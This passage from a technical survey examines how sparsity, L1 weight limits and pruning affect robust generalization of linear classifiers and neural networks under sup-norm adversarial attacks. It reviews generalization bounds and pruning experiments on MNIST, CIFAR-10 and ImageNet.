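Slow convergence might even be an advantage. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied the separator that gradient descent approaches, which is the robust separator with the smallest L2 norm. They used Gaussian inputs with n = 1,000 and d = 8,000, correct labels, and a true rule that depends only on the first coordinate. Under a sup-norm attack with ε = 0.1, this separator had higher standard and robust error than a classifier trained with an L2 penalty. Stopping gradient descent early gave a similar improvement.

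An ordinary attack of this size can push about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, which acts like label noise in training. To rule this out as the cause, Donhauser and colleagues also trained and tested with attacks that can't change the first coordinate. The true rule is then perfectly robust, but fitting the data exactly still hurt. They derived exact limits for the errors as n and d grow together and ε shrinks as 1/√d. These limits also predict that the penalty helps.

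Their explanation is that the strength of the L2 penalty determines which training examples count. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximizes the average score under attack. As the penalty approaches zero, training maximizes the lowest score under attack instead. The true rule has a high average score but a very low minimum, because some of the 1,000 inputs happen to lie almost on the boundary. A classifier can raise the scores of those inputs by using coordinates that the true rule ignores.

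A rough calculation shows how little this adds to the L2 norm. It starts with the true rule and the 100 training examples with the lowest scores. On the 7,999 coordinates other than the first, it adds the smallest vector in L2 norm that raises these 100 scores by 0.1 and leaves the other 900 unchanged. The attacker can change each of these 7,999 coordinates by up to 0.1.

| | True rule | Altered rule |
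|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1 | 1.00007 |
| L1 norm | 1 | 1.85 |
| Lowest attacked training score | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Average attacked training score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Robust error on new data | 0% | about 7% |

The added weight is spread over thousands of coordinates, so it barely changes the L2 norm but nearly doubles the L1 norm. The altered rule's lowest attacked score is more than ten times better, but the rule does clearly worse on new data.

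In the simulations, the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm closely followed the robust error as the penalty varied. So an L2 penalty made the weights sparser in this setting, because it kept training from concentrating on the hardest examples and let the attack's L1 term push the weights toward sparsity. This part of the explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations.

Wrong labels could help for the same reason. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels that no rule could fit the data under attack, the robust error of the unpenalized classifier fell. A tuned L2 penalty still did better, so they don't recommend adding noise. They also found that early stopping raised the robust accuracy of networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 MNIST images of ones and threes, after they removed the images that were hard to fit. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit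 bias taking effect late in training may contribute to the decline in robust test accuracy networks often show, but neither paper proves this for networks.

### Is a small L1 norm enough?

Switching to coordinate descent doesn't remove this problem. In the table, the lowest attacked score divided by the L1 norm is about 0.001 for the true rule and 0.009 for the altered one, so a learner that maximizes this ratio also ranks the altered rule higher. It may find a rule with a higher ratio than either, but it still concentrates on the hardest examples.

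Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers*, worked out how much this costs without an attacker. Their classifier has the smallest L1 norm among those that give every training example a score of at least 1, which is what coordinate descent approaches at ε = 0. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels are correct, and w\* is s-sparse with L2 norm 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the standard error is of order

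( ‖w\*‖₁² / n )^(1/3)

and this is both an upper and a lower bound. For s equal weights it equals (s/n)^(1/3), the same rate that Chen and colleagues found to be the best possible when the learner knows only that ‖w\*‖₁ ≤ √s. The smallest-L1 separator therefore gains almost nothing from the fact that most entries of w\* are exactly zero. Other methods do gain from it:

| Method | Order of the error, without logarithms | Examples needed to halve the error |
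|---|---|---|
| Smallest-L1 separator | (s/n)^(1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Largest average score under an L1 limit | s/√n | 4 times as many |
| Best methods for sparse rules | s/n | 2 times as many |

Stojanovic and colleagues blame the examples near the boundary here too. For a rule with one nonzero weight and n = 1,000, the true rule's lowest training score is around 1/n, or 0.001. (The paper gives the order as 1/√n, but the smallest of n Gaussian scores in absolute value is of order 1/n.) The learned classifier's lowest score, relative to its L1 norm, is at least of order 1/(n‖w\*‖₁)^(1/3), or about 0.1 ignoring constants. It gets this larger margin by tilting away from the true rule.

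This result assumes no attacker, so it doesn't establish how fast coordinate descent learns under a sup-norm attack. The L1 term in the attacked score might remove some of the unnecessary weights. But a method that learns a sparse rule slowly without an attack is unlikely to be the most efficient way to learn it under one. The second row of the table suggests an alternative that also relies on an L1 limit but doesn't require fitting every example.

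### Noisy labels

Fitting the training data exactly does more harm when some labels are wrong. Stojanovic and colleagues show that if a constant fraction of labels is randomly corrupted, the error of the smallest-L1 separator falls only as 1/√(ln(d/n)), where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of examples. When d is fixed and much larger than n, this leading term rises as data are added. With a million coordinates, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises it by about 22%.

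A slightly weaker preference for sparsity can do much better. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) replaced the L1 norm with an Lp norm, with p slightly above 1, in a setting where the true rule has one nonzero weight. When d grows faster than n², the squared distance between the learned and true directions falls at nearly 1/n, compared with 1/ln(d/n) for p = 1. With p above 1, the classifier can spread the weights that fit the wrong labels over more coordinates, where they add less to the L2 norm. These results are for ordinary error. The advantage may not carry over to robust error, because a sup-norm attacker benefits from widely spread weights.

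In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a result that covers every way of fitting noisy regression data exactly. They consider smooth functions on a d-dimensional cube, with inputs spread fairly evenly over it. Exact fitting need not worsen the best achievable rate when there is no attack, but under attack it adds a term equal to the average, over locations in the cube, of the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker only has to move an input onto a training point with large noise, where the fitted function must reproduce that noise.

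More data can make this worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In two dimensions with ε = 0.05, a typical input has about one training point within ε when n = 100 and about 100 when n = 10,000. With Gaussian noise, the largest of 100 errors is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for a single error. The added term matters much less for images, because a change of 8/255 per coordinate almost never turns one photograph into another. The harm from exact fitting must then come through the weights, as it did in the simulations with 8,000 coordinates.

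## Do L1 limits remove the dimension penalty in neural networks?

L1 limits remove the dimension penalty from some guarantees for neural networks, but not all. They cap how far a sup-norm attack can move a network's output, however many inputs the network has. This cap lets us bound the robust error without a dimension penalty by using a pessimistic substitute for the loss. Bounds on the robust loss itself still contain a power of the input dimension d, and it's unclear whether they have to.

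### Linear functions carry the penalty into networks

A feedforward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function, ρ(t) = max(t, 0)) and repeats this layer by layer:

f(x) = W_L ρ( W_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x) … ) )

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Yin and colleagues consider all networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. If every training input has Euclidean length B, they prove that for some constant c,

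Rad′ ≥ c·r·( B/√n + ε√(d/n) )

The reason is that this class contains linear functions. One hidden unit can compute ρ(⟨w, x⟩) and another ρ(−⟨w, x⟩), and their difference is ⟨w, x⟩. Later layers can pass both values on unchanged. The first matrix has spectral norm √2·‖w‖₂ and the last has √2, so the class includes every linear function with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2, provided each hidden layer has at least two units. A larger class can't have a lower complexity, so the linear lower bound still applies. With the constant derived earlier for linear classifiers, the attack's part is at least about 0.18·εr√(d/n).

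Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already proved a bound for the case with no attack, and it depends on d only through a logarithm. They also limit the sum of the Euclidean norms of the units' weight vectors in each layer. That limit doesn't help against a sup-norm attack, because this sum is only 2‖w‖₂ in the first layer of the two-unit construction.

Like any lower bound on complexity, this one concerns the worst member of the class, here perhaps a dense linear function, and doesn't show that a trained network needs this much data. A trained network with a sparse first layer also belongs to a smaller class, whose complexity can be much lower. The theorem is also about scores, whereas the error bound uses a loss between 0 and 1, whose complexity never exceeds ½, however large r is.

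### L1 limits cap the damage

Suppose the weights coming into each first-layer unit have an L1 norm of at most M₁. A sup-norm attack of size ε then changes each unit's value by at most εM₁, by the same duality as for linear classifiers, and the ReLU never enlarges a change. The second layer therefore receives a sup-norm change of size at most εM₁. If the units in layer j have L1 norms of at most Mⱼ, the output moves by at most

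ε · M₁M₂ ··· M_L

This cap doesn't contain d. With limits on the spectral norms instead, the corresponding cap is ε√d times the product of those limits, because a sup-norm attack can have Euclidean length ε√d.

A dimension-free guarantee follows in one step. If the ordinary score of an example is above the cap, no attack can flip the prediction. The robust error is therefore at most the probability that the ordinary score is at or below the cap, and an ordinary margin bound covers that probability:

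robust error ≤ (share of training examples scoring below cap + γ) + (2/γ)·Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The attack doesn't increase the complexity. For one hidden layer with M₁ = M₂ = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard argument gives Rad ≤ 2√(2·ln(2d)/n), regardless of the number of hidden units. At d = 784, this bound is about 7.7/√n.

The drawback is in the first term, because the cap can overstate the damage. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units, ρ(x) and ρ(−x), can add them to output |x|. An attack can change this output by at most ε, but M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 2, so the cap is 2ε. The cap counts both units at full strength, although only one can be active at a time. In a deep network, this slack multiplies from layer to layer.

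### Why the linear proof breaks down

The linear proof relied on the attack lowering every example's score by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. In the |x| network with ε = 0.1 and label +1, the score drops by 0.1 at x = 0.3 but by only 0.05 at x = 0.05. The worst attack also changes direction, decreasing x at 0.3 and increasing it at −0.3. Because the drop now depends on the input, it can correlate with random signs in ways that a constant drop can't.

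A single ReLU unit avoids this problem because its output never decreases as ⟨w, x⟩ increases. The worst attack is therefore the same as for a linear classifier, and the attacked score is y·max(⟨w, x⟩ − εy‖w‖₁, 0). Awasthi and colleagues prove that if ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the attack adds at most εW/(2√n) to the complexity bound, as it does for a linear classifier. They also find that positive examples whose coordinates are all at most ε in size don't contribute to the ordinary part of the bound, since the attacker can move them to zero.

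With several units, the attacker's best direction depends on which units are active, and the attack can switch units on and off. No general formula gives the worst change. Awasthi and colleagues note that even checking whether a network is robust at a given input is NP-hard.

### A surrogate loss for one hidden layer

Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by bounding the damage with a number that depends on the network but not on the input. For one hidden layer, the damage is at most ε times the largest L1 norm the input gradient could have under any on/off pattern of the hidden units. Finding that maximum means choosing a sign for every input coordinate and a state for every hidden unit, which is a hard combinatorial problem.

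They used a relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proposed. If z is a vector containing 1 and all the choices, coded as +1 or −1, the quantity to maximize is a linear function of the table of products zᵢzⱼ. The relaxation allows any positive semidefinite matrix P (one for which vᵀPv is never negative) with diagonal entries of at most 1. These matrices include every possible table of products, so the maximum over them is an upper bound on the damage, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. For the |x| network, the relaxation gives the true value, ε, while the cap gives 2ε.

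(The printed version of the inequality puts one block of coefficients in the wrong place. For a single unit with weights (1, −1) it gives ε, although the true damage can be 2ε. Pairing the constant 1 with the input signs instead of the unit states corrects this and leaves the final bound as it is.)

The resulting bound limits the spectral norms of both layers, the sum b₁ of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and the sum b₂ of the Euclidean norms of the output units' weight vectors. The attack's contribution to the complexity part is

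2εb₁b₂ / (γ√n)

This has no explicit d, and in the ordinary part d appears only in a logarithm. But b₁ is a sum over all the hidden units, so it is usually larger for wider networks. The training term also counts every example that fails the surrogate test, including some that no real attack could flip. The theorem therefore bounds robust error, but not the gap between robust training error and robust test error.

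The bound is very loose for plausible values. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units whose weight vectors each have L1 norm 1, and ten outputs whose weight vectors each have Euclidean norm 1 has b₁ = 100 and b₂ = 10. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, the attack's term is 0.82. The ordinary term, for images with Euclidean norm 10, is at least about 20,000, mostly because of its constant and logarithms. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about this network's error.

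Yin and colleagues also trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on all of MNIST. They used adversarial training by projected gradient descent and added an L1 penalty on the weights. The robust generalization gap fell as the penalty grew but, as in their linear experiment, they didn't report the robust test error or try an L2 penalty. Schmidt and colleagues had already found only a small gap on MNIST, so there was little to improve. The theorem also doesn't apply to this four-layer network, since it covers one hidden layer and a different loss. Xing and colleagues found that an L1 penalty raised robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence that such penalties can help deep networks.

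### One hidden layer, with the robust loss itself

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss directly for one hidden layer of m units. If each unit's incoming weights and the output weights have L1 norms of at most W and Λ, all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the activation is a ReLU, then under a sup-norm attack

Rad′ ≤ WΛ(1 + ε)/√n · ( 1 + √( d(m + 1)·ln 36 ) )

Using L1 instead of L2 limits on the units removes one factor of √d from the bound, but another √d remains, along with √m. For d = 784, m = 100, W = Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 590/√n, compared with 7.7/√n without an attack. Reducing the bound to 0.1 therefore takes 34 million examples instead of about 6,000.

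The width enters the bound because of the attack. Without an attack, the network that best matches a set of random signs puts all its output weight on one hidden unit, so extra units add nothing. This simplification fails under attack because the attacker has to choose one change to the input for all the units together, so the attacked score of a combination of units is not the combination of their attacked scores. Awasthi and colleagues instead use a factor that grows with the number of weights, which is about dm.

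### Deeper networks

The usual proofs for deep networks remove one layer at a time while keeping the training inputs fixed. Under attack the inputs aren't fixed, because the worst input for the whole network generally differs from the worst input for its first few layers. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing two networks at the worst input for one of them. Suppose network f has a worst-case loss of 0.9 on some example and network g has 0.6. At f's worst input, g's loss is at most 0.6, so the ordinary losses of f and g differ by at least 0.3. Two networks whose losses are close on every allowed input therefore have close worst-case losses.

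The rest is counting. The proof lays a fine grid over the possible weights, so that every network in the class is close to one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points, and with it the square of the complexity bound, is proportional to the number of weights. If each unit in layer j has incoming weights with an L1 norm of at most Mⱼ, the complexity under a sup-norm attack is at most of order

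(x_max + ε) · M₁ ··· M_L · √( N·log L / n )

where x_max is the largest input coordinate in absolute value and N is the number of weights. Limits on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) give the same expression with an additional √d. The L1 limit removes that factor, but N includes all the first-layer weights, so N is at least d times the number of units in that layer. Xiao and colleagues state the result in terms of a "width" h, which is easy to misread because h is defined to be at least d.

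They also prove a lower bound, again using linear functions. Under the L1 limits, this bound contains neither d nor the width, so there is no proof that the factor √N produced by this method is necessary.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, put the grid on the attacks instead of the weights. They pair each training example with every attack on the grid and apply an ordinary bound to this enlarged sample. The number of grid attacks is exponential in d, but the bound depends only on the square root of its logarithm, which again gives √d. The L1 norm of the first-layer units affects only how fine the grid must be, so it appears inside a logarithm and a tighter L1 limit barely changes the result.

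Their approach also covers other attacks, such as rotating and shearing an image. These take only four parameters, so the bound depends on d only through logarithms. Mustafa and colleagues point out that for sup-norm attacks on linear classifiers, the same method gives a bound of order d, where the older proofs give √d. In the linear case, at least, the extra factor of √d comes from the method rather than the attack.

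### A bound that matches the ordinary one

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed both the number of weights and the grid of attacks. Let sⱼ limit the spectral norm of layer j and aⱼ the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For ReLU networks with a margin of γ, the robust gap is, up to logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on the network, at most of order

(B̃/(γ√n)) · s₁ ··· s_L · ( Σⱼ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

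Here B̃ is the largest Euclidean length of any attacked training input. Replacing B̃ with B gives a known bound for training without an attack.

The key step is to approximate the weight matrix by a sparse one. If the absolute values of the matrix's entries sum to a, we pick k entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute values, and give each pick the weight a/k with the sign of the original entry. The average over many such draws is the original matrix, and the typical error of one draw, in Frobenius norm, is at most a/√k. For example, if a = 10, even a matrix with a million small entries is within 0.5 of one with at most 400 nonzero entries. A d × m matrix has at most (2dm)^k such substitutes, which is why the dimensions enter the bound only through a logarithm.

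Closeness in Frobenius norm also guarantees that the same substitute works for every attacked input of length up to B̃. The printed proof needs this guarantee because the substitute could otherwise depend on the attacked input, which in turn depends on the substitute.

The remaining dimension dependence is in B̃, which can be as large as B + ε√d under a sup-norm attack. Xiao and colleagues call the effect of d minimal and suggest rescaling the norms. Whether it is minimal depends on the data:

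| Images | B | ε√d | Increase in examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, typical value 0.5, ε = 8/255 | 27.7 | 1.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-like, 100 white pixels, ε = 0.3 | 10 | 8.4 | 239% |

The increase is for the same norms and margin. A smaller margin under attack would raise the requirement further.

The L1 limits in this theorem leave a factor of √d in the attack's contribution to the bound, which an L1 limit removes for a linear classifier. With a single linear layer, the theorem gives a bound of order a(B + ε√d)/√n, whereas the attack's true contribution under that limit is at most aε/(2√n). The proof uses the L1 norm to find sparse substitutes but measures the inputs in Euclidean length, so it doesn't use the duality between L1 and L∞.

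The table collects the bounds for sup-norm attacks, leaving out logarithms.

| Bound | Loss and depth | Main limits on the weights | Where d remains | Width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Surrogate, one hidden layer | Total L1 norm of first layer | Nowhere | Width through the total norm |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Robust, one hidden layer | L1 norm of each unit | √d | √m |
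| Mustafa and colleagues | Robust, any depth | Spectral and a second norm per layer | √d from the attack grid, and B + ε√d | Depth at least L^1.5, width through the norms |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | Robust, any depth | Spectral and total L1 norm per layer | B + ε√d | Both through the norms |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Robust, any depth | L1 norm of each unit | √N, which is at least √d | √N, and depth through the product of norms |

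### Counting nonzero weights and active units

The grid argument in the 2026 paper suggests that limiting the number of nonzero weights would tighten the bound. If at most k of the N weights are nonzero, the grid needs only k dimensions for each choice of which weights are nonzero, and there are at most (eN/k)^k choices. The factor N in the bound then becomes roughly k·ln(eN/k), just as the number of coordinates d became s·log(d/s) for sparse linear classifiers. With L1 limits on the units as well, the bound depends on d only through a logarithm and applies to the robust loss at any depth.

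For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, reducing the number of nonzero weights from 78,500 to 1,000 cuts the number of examples this guarantee requires by a factor of about 22. Increasing the inputs to 150,528 raises the requirement by 70% if the network still has 1,000 nonzero weights, but 192-fold if it is dense. These comparisons hold the norm limits fixed and assume that some network this sparse still fits the data under attack. The guarantee is still weak. With M₁ = M₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires about 500 million examples to bring the complexity of the smaller sparse network down to 0.1.

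Awasthi and colleagues' second theorem for one hidden layer uses patterns of unit activity instead. A pattern records which hidden units are active, inactive or exactly at zero under the worst attack on a training example. The theorem replaces √(dm) with quantities that depend on the number of patterns the training set can produce. Under further assumptions, they bound the number of distinct patterns by m^(O(1/ε²)), which can be huge when attacks are small. A second factor, the number of ways the patterns can divide up the training set, could also be very large. The theorem does not cover sup-norm attacks.

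Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studies sparse data rather than sparse weights. The networks reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements and are modeled on a sparse-recovery algorithm. All layers share one learned matrix, which helps keep a product of layer norms out of the generalization bound. The bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers times the number of rows in that matrix, yet networks with more rows were more robust in the experiments. The theory covers only Euclidean attacks produced by one method, so it is little evidence about sup-norm robustness.

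### The bounds on trained networks

Xiao and colleagues computed the norms that appear in their 2026 bounds for 88 trained models, mostly VGG networks (a standard convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the bounds exceeded 10⁹. The bounds shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so reducing a bound of 10⁹ to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many images if the norms stayed the same.

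The L1 version is worse in practice. For VGG-16, the product of the Frobenius norms was around 10¹⁵ or less, while the product of the L1-type norms was around 10²¹ or more. Switching to L1 limits removes a factor of √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, but multiplies the product of norms by about a million or more. These networks weren't trained to have small L1 norms, so a strong L1 penalty might narrow the difference. The simple guarantee from the cap also fails for these networks, because with ε = 8/255 the cap would be above 10¹⁹, and the margins were below 10.

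Even a bound of this size could be useful if it rose and fell with the measured gap. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, and give these figures for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test images | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 10.5% |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 26.3% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 58.9% |

The adversarially trained networks had larger products of norms relative to their margins, which fits the increase from 10.5% to 26.3%. The increase from 26.3% to 58.9% is harder to explain this way, because both figures come from the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the factor (B + ε)h, which replaces B in the robust bound. But with pixel values up to 1, B + ε is only 3% larger than B in the sup-norm, and the factor h may be an artifact of the proof. A smaller margin under attack could account for part of the difference, but Xiao and colleagues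 used the same margin, measured on attacked images, for both gaps.

They also varied the weight decay, which penalizes the squared L2 norm. More decay reduced the norms and the gap but made the training data harder to fit, and training failed completely at a decay of 0.01. They didn't test an L1 penalty or limit the number of nonzero weights, so although the experiments link large norms to poor robust generalization, they don't show that sparsity would reduce the data needed.

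## Do pruned networks need less data to become robust?

Pruning enforces sparsity directly by setting some of a network's weights to zero, instead of encouraging small weights. Sparse networks trained against attacks have much smaller robust generalization gaps than dense ones, but mostly because they are less accurate on the training images. A dense network is usually about as robust if its training stops early enough. Few results bear on whether pruning reduces the amount of data needed. They suggest that pruning helps mainly when a dense network would overfit, and that dense networks gain more from extra images.

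### How pruning works

The simplest method is magnitude pruning. It trains a network, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and then trains the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy, a step called fine-tuning. Pruning can happen all at once or in rounds. If each round removes a third of the remaining weights, about 13% are left after five rounds, so the network is about 87% sparse.

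A robust network may need some of its small weights, so *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learns which weights to keep. It gives each weight an importance score and computes the network's output using only the highest-scoring weights. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, but not the weights, to lower the loss under attack. The method then fixes the resulting choice of weights, called a mask, and fine-tunes the weights that are left. The starting scores matter a lot. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, scores proportional to the trained weights led to 41.7% robust accuracy, while random starting scores led to at most 36.8%.

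According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialized dense network already contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Its Robust Bird method first trains a dense network without attacks for a few epochs (passes over the data), until the set of largest weights stops changing much. It then resets those weights to their starting values and trains only them against attacks.

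Their Flying Bird method trains a sparse network from the start, beginning with a random mask. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes some of the smallest weights and restores an equal number of others where the loss has the steepest gradient. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity, removing more weights when the robust generalization gap has been growing and restoring more when the validation loss has stalled.

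Pruning can also remove whole filters, the small blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. This makes the network faster on ordinary hardware, whereas zeroing scattered weights gives little speedup without special support. But removing filters lowers robustness more. Sehwag and colleagues found that removing half the filters from a VGG-16 network by magnitude lowered its robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%. Using learned scores to choose the filters gave 38.0%, while using them to remove 90% of the individual weights gave 49.5%.

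As with linear classifiers, having few nonzero weights doesn't guarantee a small L1 norm. A hidden unit with 1,000 weights of 0.01 has an L1 norm of 10. If pruning leaves 100 of these weights and fine-tuning raises each to 0.1, the norm is 10 again. Magnitude pruning also keeps the weights that contribute most to the norm. For weights drawn from a Gaussian, removing the smallest 90% leaves 26% of the L1 norm, even before fine-tuning. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for producing pruned, robust networks. One limits both the number of weights and their L1 norm by adding an L1 penalty during adversarial training and then removing the smallest weights.

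### Networks trained without attacks

Some of the early evidence came from networks trained without adversarial examples. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pruned classifiers in rounds and then attacked them. For sup-norm attacks, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a randomized version of it. FGSM computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

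The first experiments used linear classifiers on MNIST. Under sup-norm attacks with ε = 0.1, sparser classifiers were more accurate, until pruning started to hurt their ordinary accuracy. Sparsity didn't help against Euclidean attacks. For classifiers that distinguish ones from sevens, the average Euclidean change needed to fool them fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001. This agrees with the duality argument, in which the L1 norm of the weights matters only for sup-norm attacks. FGSM is a reliable test here because a single step finds the worst sup-norm attack on a two-class linear classifier, if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

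In neural networks, moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, and heavy pruning reduced it. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks that others had published. Pruning raised accuracy under FGSM from 26.6% to 38.2% in a network with two hidden layers and 98.2% sparsity, but lowered it from 78.9% to 67.9% in a convolutional network with 99.1% sparsity. With an L1 penalty on hidden-unit activations instead of weights, robustness similarly rose and then fell. Accuracy under FGSM was 29% when 45% of the units feeding the last layer were inactive, 40% when 76% were, and 21% when 95% were.

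Guo and colleagues' theory for networks is less convincing than their theory for linear classifiers. A prediction is safe from any change to the input smaller than the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can change nearby. They prove that an upper bound on this rate falls, on average, as each weight becomes more likely to be zero. But removing weights can also shrink the lead, which the theorem doesn't address. Setting every weight to zero, for example, would minimize the rate but also eliminate the lead.

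In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed whole filters and layers and fine-tuned only on unperturbed images. Removing about 10% of the filters in a 56-layer residual network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255 from 21.6% to 25.3%. The gain was only 0.6 points for MobileNetV2, a compact network, and VGG-16 lost 2.2 points. Training the smaller residual network from scratch also raised accuracy by 1.6 or 3.6 points, depending on how long it was trained, so the improvement didn't require weights from the larger network.

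These attacks were probably too weak to test the neural networks. A network's loss can curve sharply near an input, so one large step may miss attacks that several small steps would find. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a normally trained VGG-16 with 50 steps of projected gradient descent at the same ε, cutting its accuracy from 95% to 0%. The 21.6% and 25.3% in Jordao and Pedrini's experiment may therefore reflect how often a weak attack fails more than how many images are safe. Piras and colleagues raise the same concern about FGSM.

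The more recent *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) uses a multi-step attack to compare a dense network with an 80% sparse one on two image collections, apparently without adversarial training. The sparse network was more accurate at nearly every attack strength, but the two networks were also trained with different methods, so the advantage may not come from sparsity.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proposes a clearer mechanism. It puts a linear projection in front of a small network. A sparse projection gave higher accuracy under attack than a dense one, including under black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients. The paper attributes this to smaller dual norms, so the mechanism is closer to the linear theory than to pruning.

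Pruning can make a normally trained network robust to strong attacks if the attacks guide which weights are kept. Sehwag and colleagues raised a VGG-16 network's robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5% by removing half its weights and leaving the rest unchanged. An adversarially trained dense network reached 51.9%. Learning which weights to keep in this way is a form of adversarial training, except that it doesn't adjust the weights' values.

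### Pruning with adversarial training

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, trained dense networks against attacks, pruned them in four ways, and trained them against attacks again. They tested the networks with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy after magnitude pruning across the whole network. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

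| Network and data | Dense | 30% sparse | 60% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 46.6% | 49.6% | 47.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.4% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.7% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Across all four pruning methods, the pruned network beat the dense one in only 4 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10, and never by more than about half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the dense one in 14 of 19. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results hardly support their conclusion that sparsity improves robustness.

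Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so the results may differ because pruning helps when images are scarce. But the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, and Wang and colleagues used different rules for when to stop training on each. The pruned networks also had a second round of adversarial training that the dense ones apparently didn't get, which could explain part of the gain.

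Wang and colleagues distinguish between having few nonzero weights and having weights close to zero. Their theorem limits how fast a network's output can change by a product of weight norms, so it supports the claim that small weights help robustness. They try to extend this to the number of nonzero weights by setting the exponent of the norm to p = 0, which the theorem doesn't allow because it requires 1/p + 1/q = 1. They also misstate the conclusion, writing that a higher proportion of nonzero weights makes a model more robust, when they mean a lower one.

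Sehwag and colleagues found that sparsity reduces robust accuracy more than standard accuracy. They trained small networks with four convolutional layers from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity, networks trained against attacks of size 8/255 kept 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy, while networks given standard training kept 92% of the dense network's standard accuracy. Larger networks lost less accuracy but followed the same pattern.

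Choosing the mask well avoids much of this loss. A 99% sparse VGG-16 trained from scratch had 24.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pruning a dense robust network by weight magnitude raised this to 34.1%, and pruning by learned scores raised it to 41.7%. In one case, on a set of photographed house numbers called SVHN, pruning 90% of a wide residual network clearly improved its robust accuracy, from 60.1% to 62.8%.

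ImageNet gave the opposite result. At ε = 4/255, a dense ResNet-50 had 32.0% robust accuracy, compared with 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so having few images per class is not enough to make pruning help. Removing weights does little to help a network that already fits its attacked training images poorly.

### Retesting the methods with stronger attacks

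Only 9 of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed had faced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is usually harder to resist than projected gradient descent alone. Piras and colleagues retested the 11 methods with usable code at ε = 8/255. They also tested the dense robust networks that five of the methods start from, so we can see what pruning cost. These are three of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

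| Method | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP (learned scores and layer sparsities) | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA (learned scores) | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM (shrinks weights, then prunes the smallest) | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |

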